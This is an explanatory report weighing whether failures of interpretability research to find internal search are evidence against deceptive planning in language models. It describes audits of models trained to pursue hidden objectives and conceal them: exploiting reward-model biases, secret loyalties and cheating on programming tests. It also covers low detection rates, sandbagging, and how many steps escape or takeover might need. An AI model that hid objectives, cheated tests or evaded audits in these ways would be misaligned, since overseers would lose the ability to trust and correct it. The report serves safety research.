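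*Before the Choice* (2026) discusses work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found that language models' internal representations preserve information about correct continuations that the models don't use. This information is not enough to show that a model compared the alternatives. The model might have computed what would follow from each continuation, its activity might reflect how the task is structured, or the tool used to read the activity might have learned to reconstruct the alternatives. More than one of these explanations can be true.

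Backward planning is closer to search, because a goal influences which steps the model takes. Lindsey and colleagues found another example in Haiku's written reasoning, where the model worked backward from a target answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it. In both cases, the researchers traced how one goal shaped the steps toward it, but did not show the model comparing several routes or goals by their results.

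The Sokoban evidence was stronger in this respect, because researchers saw routes weaken when the routes ran into walls. None of the rhyme studies has tried a comparable test, which would make "rabbit" a bad ending without weakening its associations with "carrot" and "grab it", perhaps by imposing a rule on the line that no sensible sentence ending in "rabbit" could satisfy. If the model then switched to "habit" at the line break, and researchers could trace the switch to a representation of the failed line, they would have evidence that the model evaluates plans by their consequences.

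## Networks whose mechanism is known in advance: measuring what the methods miss

If researchers ran such a test on a language model and saw no sign that it evaluated its plans, either the model doesn't evaluate them or the method missed it. To judge which is more likely, they need to know the method's detection rate, meaning how often it finds a mechanism that is present. The most direct way to measure this is to build networks with a known mechanism, then ask people or programs to recover it without telling them what it is.

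### Casper's puzzles

The two puzzles that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved were an early version of this test. Casper had trained each network on labels from a secret rule, and the solvers had to work out the rule. For the digit classifier, they confirmed their explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right. But one person found the rule without looking inside the network, by experimenting with the classifier and using the reference image, which Casper had published as a hint.

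The second rule was a short program that took two numbers, *x* and *y*, and kept a running total. It added 3 if *x*² was less than 200√*y*, subtracted 2 if *y*² was less than 600√*x*, and made further adjustments, one of which used the remainder after dividing *x*^1.5, rounded down, by 8. The label depended on whether the final total was below zero. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that the network did almost all of the computation in its embeddings, the first step, which turns each number into activations. They did not explain why it made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between the two labels.

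These results don't give a detection rate. Several other people told Casper they had got stuck, but nobody knows how many tried. The second puzzle shows that training a network on a program's outputs doesn't necessarily teach it the program. The network seems to have interpolated, so the solvers' failure to recover the program doesn't count as a miss.

In a separate study, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give a wrong answer chosen by whoever planted them. They then showed people images that interpretability tools had produced to reveal the triggers. With the best tool, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

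### Training a network to contain a given circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made 86 small transformers, each designed to perform its task using a known circuit. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Most of the weights in Tracr's networks are zero, which makes them very unnatural, so the researchers trained new networks to carry out the same steps. The remaining circuit is a simplified version of the one for indirect objects.

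Before training, each step of the circuit is assigned to a component of the network. Training then penalizes the network for breaking any of three rules.

1. The network must give the right output.
2. If the researchers replace the activity of an assigned component with its activity on another input, the output must change just as it would in the original circuit.
3. If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output must not change.

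Suppose the circuit computes 3*x* + 2 by first working out 3*x*. For an input of 1, the first step gives 3 and the answer is 5. If the researchers replace that 3 with 12, the first step's result for an input of 4, the circuit gives 14, so the network must give 14 too. The researchers added the third rule to an earlier method. Without it, components outside the circuit also affected the output, so the planted circuit was not the whole mechanism.

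Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to test five automatic methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between components by their apparent importance. A method's score on a network is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. A method called ACDC did best overall. The table shows how often a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from each other method, counting ties as half.

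| Method | How it finds the circuit | ACDC scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Tests connections one by one, working back from the output | – |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates every connection's effect from several gradients | 56% |
| Subnetwork probing (connections) | Learns which connections it can switch off | 54% |
| Subnetwork probing (components) | Learns which components it can switch off | 74% |
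| Attribution patching | Estimates every connection's effect from one gradient | 91% |

The difference between ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. An earlier comparison, mostly using circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good, but Gupta and colleagues found a difference between the two methods when they used circuits known in advance.

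The ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. The InterpBench networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they followed the rules perfectly. The small gradients could explain why plain attribution patching did so badly. On ordinary language models, Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn what to switch off worked best. With no known circuits for comparison, they measured how well each circuit they found reproduced the model's behavior. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition on the same benchmark, reports gains from combining methods and from discarding components with unstable contributions. Discarding those components might also remove a mechanism that a model uses on only some inputs.

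The planted circuits are also imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all activity outside the circuit with its average, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% across the 14 classification tasks. Replacing so much activity can push a network outside its normal range, so a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is wrong.

### Language models with a hidden objective

Other researchers plant an objective in a full-sized language model and ask auditors to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave such a model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained. Three teams found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and analysis of the training data.

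*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, of the model that recommended chocolate for soup. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

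Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this model to test natural language autoencoders. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. In the test, an automated agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

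Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

Even with the best tool in this test, at least 85% of audits missed the objective. Repeating the audit would help. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one of twenty would succeed. But real attempts probably tend to fail for the same reasons, and someone would still have to pick out the correct report.

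Even this rate depended on knowing which layer to use, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases there. When they trained autoencoders on a layer two thirds of the way through, the results mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

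In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviors, 14 in all, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They combined two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

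With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write varied passages for the model being studied to continue, without using that model's internals.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had then been explicitly penalized for confessing. Tools that examine a model's internals helped somewhat with the easiest group but made the agent slightly less successful on models trained with those penalties.

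The agent sometimes missed a behavior even when its tool had provided a relevant clue. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested for cheating. The detection rates therefore depend on both the tool and its user, and a better investigator might detect more with the same tool.

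### No benchmark plants a search

None of the published descriptions of these benchmarks includes a planted search or planning algorithm. InterpBench's tasks include reversing a list, counting letters and detecting spam from keywords. The closest task to search may be replacing a number with the next prime, which a person might do by testing one number after another. But a network with few possible inputs can store the answers instead.

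The audits plant behaviors or objectives in a model without specifying the algorithm that produces them. A model trained to please reward models might compare possible answers by how well they would score, or it might have learned many separate habits. As the chocolate example showed, training can produce such habits even in a model that represents the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that natural language autoencoders can't currently reveal what algorithm a model implements, so winning the audit with one wouldn't show which of these the model does.

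So nobody has measured the detection rate for search, *b* in the earlier formula, or its ratio to the rate for heuristics. The Sokoban probe missed how the network evaluates its plans. This single, informal result doesn't establish a rate, but it shows that competent researchers can miss the evaluation step even when they are looking for it.

A proper test seems feasible. Gupta and colleagues planted the indirect-object circuit by hand, so someone could probably do the same with a small procedure that scores three moves and picks the best. A second network could look up the same answers in a stored table. If researchers analyzed both without knowing which was which, their success rates on each would give a first estimate of the ratio the argument depends on. The result would still apply only to small networks and one kind of search.

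### Why planted mechanisms may be easier to find

Gupta and colleagues also measured how often replacing a single component's activity changed a network's answer. In their network for identifying indirect objects, replacing the typical component in the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time. In the corresponding circuit in GPT-2 Small, which learned the task from ordinary text, it did so 1.4% of the time, and some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. This is partly because each step in the planted circuit takes up an entire layer, while the natural circuit consists of individual attention heads. But the natural mechanism also seems to be more spread out, with more backups, which makes it harder to find. In most cases, ACDC did at least as well on Tracr's highly artificial networks as on the more natural-looking ones.

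Planted objectives can leave another kind of clue. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its activity over the first few tokens.

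This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to that subject. When the researchers added the difference to the activity of a model trained on false baking facts, the model answered a request for a joke with text about baking a cake. An automated investigator that could see the differences identified the general subject for 91% of the models, and recovered much of the detail for 30%. The best investigator without access to the differences identified the general subject for 39% and recovered much of the detail for 1%, even with ten times as many questions.

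The likely reason is that all the training examples share a subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always representing that subject. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning mostly removed the clue, although some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

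Because ordinary training uses varied data, a mechanism that developed during it would probably leave no such trace. If the mechanism developed in the first stage of training, investigators would also have no earlier version of the model to compare with the finished one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems arise more diffusely.

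Measured detection rates are therefore probably too high for mechanisms that arise naturally, but the true rates could still be higher in some cases. The AuditBench models were specifically trained not to confess, unlike a model with an ordinary habit, and the small gradients in InterpBench made some methods perform worse than they may elsewhere. Planting mechanisms distorts the ratio of the two detection rates only if it helps researchers find one kind of mechanism more than the other.

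### Explanations of networks that compute nothing

Methods can also find mechanisms that aren't there. In 2009, to warn their field about this, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many points that some matched by chance.

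In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They cite studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

Their remedy is to repeat each analysis on randomized copies of the network and check whether the real one gives a stronger result. They tried this with probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 20 randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers. In another model, Pythia-160M, a probe for the locations of places passed in the later layers.

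With only 20 copies, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a trained layer fails the test if even one random copy matches it. The probes on random networks were also picking up real information, because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. A probe can still learn which scrambled words tend to appear in good reviews, but its success doesn't show that the network worked out the sentiment.

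Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the data often fit several incompatible explanations. If a network has two pathways that can each produce the answer, a circuit containing either one alone will pass the usual tests, so a circuit containing only a heuristic can pass even when the network also runs a search.

### Do false positives favor heuristics or planning?

Lists of features that respond to recognizable patterns are the weakest evidence for heuristics, because sparse autoencoders produce similar features for transformers with random weights. A researcher who only labeled features would probably find what looked like a bag of simple detectors in almost any network. The arithmetic studies have better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues disabled particular heuristics and predicted which sums the model would get wrong. This test wouldn't work on a random network, because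 a random network can't add.

Probes can create a false impression of planning in the same way. Ma and Rui's probes found rhyme information in models that did not use it. In the chess study, Jenner and colleagues also tested their probe on a random network, as Méloux and colleagues recommend. Its accuracy there was 15%, far above the 1.6% expected from picking one of the 64 squares at random. Comparing the probe only with random guessing would therefore have overstated the evidence for look-ahead, but its 92% accuracy on the trained network is much too high to dismiss.

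Written descriptions of a model's activity are at particular risk of overstating planning, because the language model that writes them may add a plausible intention that the activity doesn't contain. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often include made-up details of the text the model was reading, though they are more reliable about general themes. Those errors can be found by checking the text, but claims about what a model intends can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment on the "rabbit" couplet, in which they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activity and added it to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme to fit the new description about half the time, which is much better evidence of a plan than the description alone.

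Audits can also produce false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by adding a direction to their activations. The models often admitted to misbehavior they hadn't engaged in, and the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses for each right one, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to measuring a false positive rate in a different test, of whether Claude privately suspects that it is being evaluated. Their method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

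A comparison with random networks can show that a trained network has learned something, but not whether it learned a heuristic or a search. To tell which, researchers would need to compare it with a trained network known to do the same task without searching, such as the one with the stored table.

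## What a failure to find search shows

Researchers have looked inside neural networks and seldom found search. This could be strong evidence that networks seldom search, or almost no evidence, depending on how likely the researchers were to find search if it was there. Someone who glances around a small room and sees no animals can rule out an elephant, but not fleas.

### When absence is evidence

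The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. One of Sober's examples is the search for fossils of animals intermediate in form between two living species. Such animals must have existed if evolution is gradual and the two species share an ancestor, but they may not have existed if the species have separate ancestors.

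Suppose that intermediate animals certainly existed if there was a common ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing if the ancestors were separate. Suppose also that if they existed, an expedition has a 1% chance of finding a fossil of one. The chance of a find is then 1% with a common ancestor and 0.5% without, so a find doubles the odds of a common ancestor. The chance of finding nothing is 99% with a common ancestor and 99.5% without, so finding nothing lowers the odds by only about half a percent. Sober concludes that the slogan is false if taken literally, but that an absence is typically not much evidence.

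Interpretability researchers who fail to find search usually find heuristics instead. Sober notes that in such cases we should ask how probable the more specific observation was under each hypothesis. Finding heuristics is evidence against search only to the extent that researchers would be less likely to find them in a network that also searched. The Sokoban network builds its search out of local rules, and the chess network looks ahead, but a preference for safe moves sometimes overrides the result. Researchers studying networks like these would expect to find heuristics whether or not the networks also searched.

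The tool can also determine the result. Sober discusses a fishing example that originated with the physicist Arthur Eddington. If a net can't hold small fish, every fish in it will be large, whether all the fish in the lake are large or only half of them are. Similarly, a method that can represent only simple detectors would produce a catalog of simple detectors from almost any network.

A reply to Sober interprets the slogan differently, as the claim that an absence is typically not *objective* evidence, because there is often no objective basis for saying how probable it was. This fits interpretability well, because nobody has measured the detection rate for search. Two people who disagree about that rate can draw different conclusions from the same failure to find search without either making a logical error.

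Most people who cite the absence of search haven't looked inside a network themselves. They infer it from the published research, much as someone might conclude that there was no earthquake because the news didn't report one. *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* presents the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of when this is reliable. The source has to provide "epistemic coverage", which means roughly that, for most claims of the relevant kind, people who rely on the source will have evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. For the interpretability literature to cover search, researchers have to look in the right place, use a method that would find it, and publish the result. If the chances of these were 40%, 60% and 95%, a reader would hear of an existing search mechanism only about 23% of the time, even though researchers almost always published what they found.

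### How far a null result should change an estimate

Let *s* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a network searches internally, and let *d* be the detection rate. Assume for now that the method never reports search where there is none. By Bayes' rule, the probability of search after a null result is

*s*(1 − *d*) / (*s*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *s*).

If 300 of a thousand networks search, *s* is 0.3. With a detection rate of 0.25, researchers find search in 75 of the 300 and miss it in 225. They also find none in the 700 that don't search, so 225 of the 925 networks with a null result, or 24%, contain search. With a detection rate of 0.9, researchers miss only 30, and the share falls to 30 of 730, or 4%.

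These numbers are illustrative, as are the ones below, because nobody knows the right values for any real network.

Repeated failures to find search can add up to strong evidence that it is absent. Ten independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of detecting an existing search mechanism, would all miss it only 5.6% of the time, so ten null results would lower the probability that one exists from 30% to about 2%. But if the other nine attempts would miss whatever the first one misses, their null results add no further evidence.

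A case in between may be more realistic. Suppose that half of all search mechanisms are undetectable by current methods, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of finding one of the others. The average detection rate is still 0.25, but ten null results lower the probability only to 18%, and a thousand more would leave it at about 18%.

| Attempts that found nothing | Chance of missing search that is there | Probability of search afterwards |
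|---|---|---|
| One, detection rate 0.25 | 75% | 24% |
| One, detection rate 0.9 | 10% | 4% |
| Ten independent, 0.25 each | 6% | 2% |
| Ten with one shared blind spot, 0.25 each | 75% | 24% |
| Ten, with half of search mechanisms undetectable | 50% | 18% |

Many of the studies cited for the heuristic picture have the same limitations. Three groups explained how models add, but addition doesn't require search, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether models search on other tasks. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed all leave out how the model determines what to attend to, however many are made. A study using a second method with different weaknesses is therefore usually more informative than another study using the first method.

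False positives weaken a null result further. If a method with a detection rate of 0.25 also gives a positive result for 10% of networks that have no search, a null result lowers the probability of search from 30% to 26% instead of 24%. A positive result also becomes much weaker evidence, raising the probability only to 52%.

Failing to find a mechanism is also weaker evidence of its absence if the network would use it only rarely. Suppose a model searches on one prompt in 10,000, and researchers examine 500 random prompts with a perfect tool. They have about a 5% chance of seeing any search. If they see none, a prior estimate of 30% that the model searches at this rate should fall only to 29%. This makes it hard to rule out deceptive alignment with null results, because a deceptive model might behave differently only in rare situations, though it would presumably have to consider its own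 training more often than that.

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, wrote in 2025 that if their methods failed to find problems, this would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance they had missed the problem. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, but the detection rate for search could be lower if search is harder to trace than other computation, or higher if a search leaves traces on many prompts.

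### Which kinds of search a null result excludes

If we use a single detection rate, we assume that search is one kind of thing. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) describe search very broadly as narrowing a large space of candidates to one that satisfies some criterion. They measure this narrowing in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. A network could use heuristics to eliminate all but four of the options, which takes eight bits, and then compare the remaining four by their consequences, which takes two. A perfect description of the heuristics would explain 80% of the narrowing but leave out the step that made the final choice.

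The candidates may also be hard to recognize. Master chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are in random positions. A network that compressed its options similarly could search over far fewer candidates, but NicholasKees and janus expect compressed representations to be harder to detect because they lose some of the regularities that distinguish a signal from noise. A network might also search over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player may begin by looking for threats that any good move must answer, and someone planning a long journey knows they will have to get to an airport before they know much else about the trip. A researcher who looked only for representations of complete moves or journeys would find none at that stage.

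Researchers often test something narrower than the hypothesis they care about. They may want to know whether a network proposes candidates, but a linear probe can only detect candidates that the network represents linearly. The 2024 Sokoban study had this problem when its probe failed to find the values of the network's plans.

A separate, general-purpose search module should be the easiest kind of search to find. Because it would have to work for many problems, the rest of the network would have to supply its goal as an input. Researchers could therefore look for components that are active across many different tasks and that search for something different when that input changes. NicholasKees and janus suggest that even a network trained for a single goal might benefit from such a module, because breaking a problem into parts creates subgoals, each of which needs its own search.

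*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that the search-like computation in current networks is unlikely to be modular. It predicts that a general-purpose language model would use different circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, even though one standard search algorithm can play both. If so, there would be no single component to find and no clear point at which a model began to search. Networks would gradually acquire more pieces of search procedures, mixed in with their heuristics. The essay also argues that we would probably learn little from small networks. It compares studying how toy models play chess to trying to understand how adults would plan to take over the world by studying how babies plan hand movements.

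This account creates a problem for people who worry about hidden search, because the less sharply search differs from heuristics, the less clear it is what researchers have failed to find. Under a loose enough definition, even an attention head searches, since it scores many earlier positions and gives some of them more weight. This report's definition of internal search excludes most such cases because it requires the network to evaluate candidate actions or outcomes. But a network that partly evaluates two or three options would still be hard to classify.

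By contrast, researchers have found planning within single narrow tasks. The Sokoban and rhyme studies show that networks sometimes plan, and the remaining disagreement is about how common planning is and how much it resembles search.

The table splits the 30% from the earlier example among three kinds of search, treated as mutually exclusive for simplicity, and shows how a single null result would affect each share.

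| Kind of search | Probability before | Assumed detection rate | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate general-purpose module | 5% | 0.8 | 1% |
| Search spread through the network | 15% | 0.1 | 15% |
| Planning within a narrow task | 10% | 0.4 | 7% |

The total probability falls only from 30% to 23%, but the probability of a module falls close to zero. A null result could therefore reassure someone who feared that a language model contained a tidy optimizer with a replaceable goal, if the detection rate for modules is anywhere near that high. It should hardly change the mind of someone who feared a search spread through the whole network.

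### Three claims about heuristics

People often say that a network "uses heuristics", which can mean any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that heuristics exist in the network and contribute to some behavior. Interpretability researchers have established this many times. For example, when Nikankin and colleagues disabled particular heuristic neurons, models made mistakes on the sums those heuristics applied to.

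A stronger claim is that heuristics are sufficient for the behavior. To show this, researchers have to remove everything else and find that the behavior survives. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B came close to passing this test. But heuristics that are sufficient on the tested prompts may not be sufficient on others, and the rest of the network may still have contributed to the behavior. In the Dallas example, the shortcut to Austin might be enough on some prompts, even though the model also reaches the answer by first working out that Dallas is in Texas.

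The strongest claim is that the model contains nothing except heuristics. No study of one behavior can establish this. The neurons that do arithmetic are a small share of Llama3-8B, and even a complete account of them would not show what the others do when the model writes a story or plans a series of actions. To support the claim, researchers would need an explanation of a large and representative share of the model's behavior, or a method that would detect search wherever it occurred, and they have neither for any large language model.

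Step 3 of the original argument, that trained networks compute mostly by heuristics, is a weaker claim than this. A partial sample could support it if researchers chose the sample in a way that didn't favor heuristics. But the conclusion about deceptive alignment needs more than "mostly", since a model that relies on heuristics for 99% of its behavior could use search for the rest.

### Does hidden search become untestable?

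Defenders of the heuristic picture can fairly complain that critics keep moving the supposed search to places nobody has looked. When researchers explain addition, critics reply that addition doesn't need search. When they explain a feature in a large model, critics say the search may be in the reconstruction error, or else in the attention patterns or a larger model. No evidence can refute a hypothesis defended this way. When nobody found the weapons of mass destruction that the US government had cited to justify invading Iraq in 2003, Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, answered doubters that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

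In the table above, search spread through the network made up half of the total probability of search before the null result and about two thirds afterwards. It is reasonable to conclude that if the network searches, its search is more likely to be spread out than we thought before. But the probability of spread-out search did not rise, and the total probability of search fell. Someone who started with a 30% probability of search and still says 30% after a series of informative failures has made an error. So has someone who only ever lowers their estimate of the detection rate after learning the result.

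Critics can avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds. The search hypothesis has testable versions. For example, if researchers tried to distinguish networks with a planted search from networks with a lookup table, and detected the search nine times out of ten, null results from similar networks would be strong evidence against search. Defenders of the heuristic picture also need to say what would change their minds, since they admit that almost any computation can be broken down into a large enough bag of heuristics.

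Geologists have dealt with a similar problem. The geologist Bell rejected the idea that a region had once been submerged, arguing that submergence would have left abundant evidence and that other geologists could cite only a few scattered traces. Bell also had to answer the suggestion that glaciers had since removed the evidence. Brewer, writing on the philosophy of geology, defends arguments from absence partly because they give researchers a framework for investigating such auxiliary hypotheses. For interpretability, the most important auxiliary hypothesis is that researchers would have found search if it were there.

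### Who has the burden of proof?

Defenders can also say that those who believe in hidden search should show that it exists. Nobody has to disprove every mechanism someone can imagine, and heuristics already explain much of what researchers have understood, so adding an unseen search process looks like an unnecessary complication.

This is a fair reply to anyone who asserts that a particular model searches. It doesn't justify asserting that the model doesn't search, because that is also a claim about the model's internals and needs evidence too. Someone who says that nobody knows has made neither claim. Parsimony counts against search only where the known heuristics fully explain the behavior. Where they don't, some further mechanism must produce the unexplained behavior, and the open question is what kind.

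The burden of proof also depends on how people plan to use the answer. A developer who argues that a model is safe to release because it can't plan deceptively is relying on the absence of search, and ought to give evidence for that absence. A researcher who proposes an expensive safety measure against hidden search should give some reason to expect hidden search. Neither rule changes the probability that the model searches, and people can agree that it is 24% but disagree about whether that is low enough.

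### The cost of search

The defenders' arguments about limited computation avoid the problem of coverage. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that training might favor search because a search procedure can compactly replace a complicated policy, as a short program that looks for good chess moves can replace a large book of openings. Critics reply that short programs are often slow. Human programmers like them because programmers' time costs more than computer time, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Operations that a network uses to evaluate bad options are not available for better rules of thumb.

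Search takes even more parameters in a transformer. Each layer normally has its own weights, so a network that evaluates options at several successive layers has to learn the evaluation procedure once for each layer. Evaluating five options at the same layer and the same position in the text takes five copies of the procedure.

This is a serious argument, but it affects the starting probability, not the detection rate. If it persuades someone to start at 10% instead of 30%, a null result with a detection rate of 0.25 lowers their estimate to about 8%. Their confidence that the network doesn't search then comes mostly from this argument, not from the interpretability evidence.

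The argument is most convincing against a search that lists many options and evaluates each in full. It is weaker against a search that first compresses the options or uses constraints to eliminate most of them. A language model can also evaluate options at different positions in the text, using the same weights at each position. One proponent of the argument grants that search might develop where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. The Sokoban network shows that ordinary training can produce search with a fixed amount of computation, though this network has the advantage of running the same layers repeatedly.

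Some language models may now have that advantage too. In a looped transformer, activity passes through the same layers more than once, so the model can reuse a procedure without learning a separate copy at each depth, though each pass still takes computation. A few openly available models work this way, including Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. Press reports say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does something similar, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

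### Tests of what a model can do in one pass

Researchers can also test for search without examining a network's internals, by giving the model a task that requires search and allowing no written reasoning. In an early test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo read a list of options, each with a number they could look up by a simple rule, and had to pick the option with the highest number. Both did much better when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list, so that it could work out each number as it read, but failed if they came afterwards. In that case it also had trouble working out the number for a single option, so its failure may have had little to do with comparing options.

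*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports a much larger test of planning. A model reads a description of a network of points in which several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point, and must name the first step toward a target at the end of one branch. All the branches look alike near the start, so the model can't guess the answer from local clues. With three points on each branch, for example, it could work back from the target to the point before it, then to the point before that, which is the answer.

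The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it feedback only on its answer. A small transformer with eight layers learned to handle branches of up to three points, which Xu and colleagues count as three planning steps. Much larger models, including GPT-4o, managed four or five. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, so they gave it examples in the prompt, and it reached seven. These limits are generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with any of the five branch counts tested. When allowed to write out the intermediate steps, models learned to solve twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

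Defenders can reasonably cite these results as evidence that deep planning within one pass is hard for language models to learn. Incomplete circuits or reconstruction errors can't explain the results. But the tests have other limitations as evidence against search.

The ceiling applies mainly to what models discover when every training problem is equally hard. Models that learned to solve five-step problems could also solve problems of up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps had failed. Xu and colleagues also describe earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard problems, which ordinary training data also contain. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer with *k* layers can carry out one kind of graph search while looking 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps ahead, or 33 steps for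 eight layers. Training can find this solution, but only with suitably chosen examples of written reasoning, so the proof doesn't show that a typical model learns it.

The task also tests how many steps a model can chain together more directly than it tests search. Attention patterns suggested that the small transformer succeeded by tracing the path backward from the target. Each point on that path has only one predecessor, so the model never has to compare alternatives. A model could pass this test without internal search, and a model that fails it at eight steps could still be able to compare several options two steps ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* also mentions an earlier study that found a circuit for working backward in a transformer trained to find paths through trees.

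Estimates of what models can do in one pass can also become outdated within a single generation. In a small set of tests without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. The tester estimated that Astra could manage chains of four or five such steps, compared with two or three for Sol. Following a chain of facts isn't search, and because each step requires the model to recall a fact, these steps aren't comparable to steps along a branch.

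It is unclear how many steps a model would need to deceive its developers. The same tester guessed that up to three might be enough for simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and that escaping or taking over would need many more. The agent in Hubinger and colleagues' grid example needs only a short comparison of two plans, although it would first have to know a lot about how its training works. Models can also spread a longer search over many passes by reasoning in writing, which developers have some chance of reading.

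### Bias is not evidence of search

These weaknesses in the evidence against search are not evidence for it. If a method could never detect search, a null result would leave a 30% estimate that a network searches unchanged. The estimate could rise only if null results were more likely when a network searches than when it doesn't. That could happen if, for example, a model that searches also learns to hide its internal activity from researchers, but this would need its own evidence.

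A critic who shows that researchers were bound to find heuristics weakens one reason for thinking that networks don't search. To argue that a network does search, the critic needs positive evidence, such as routes that weaken when they reach a wall, or at least a reason to think that the network's training rewarded comparing options.
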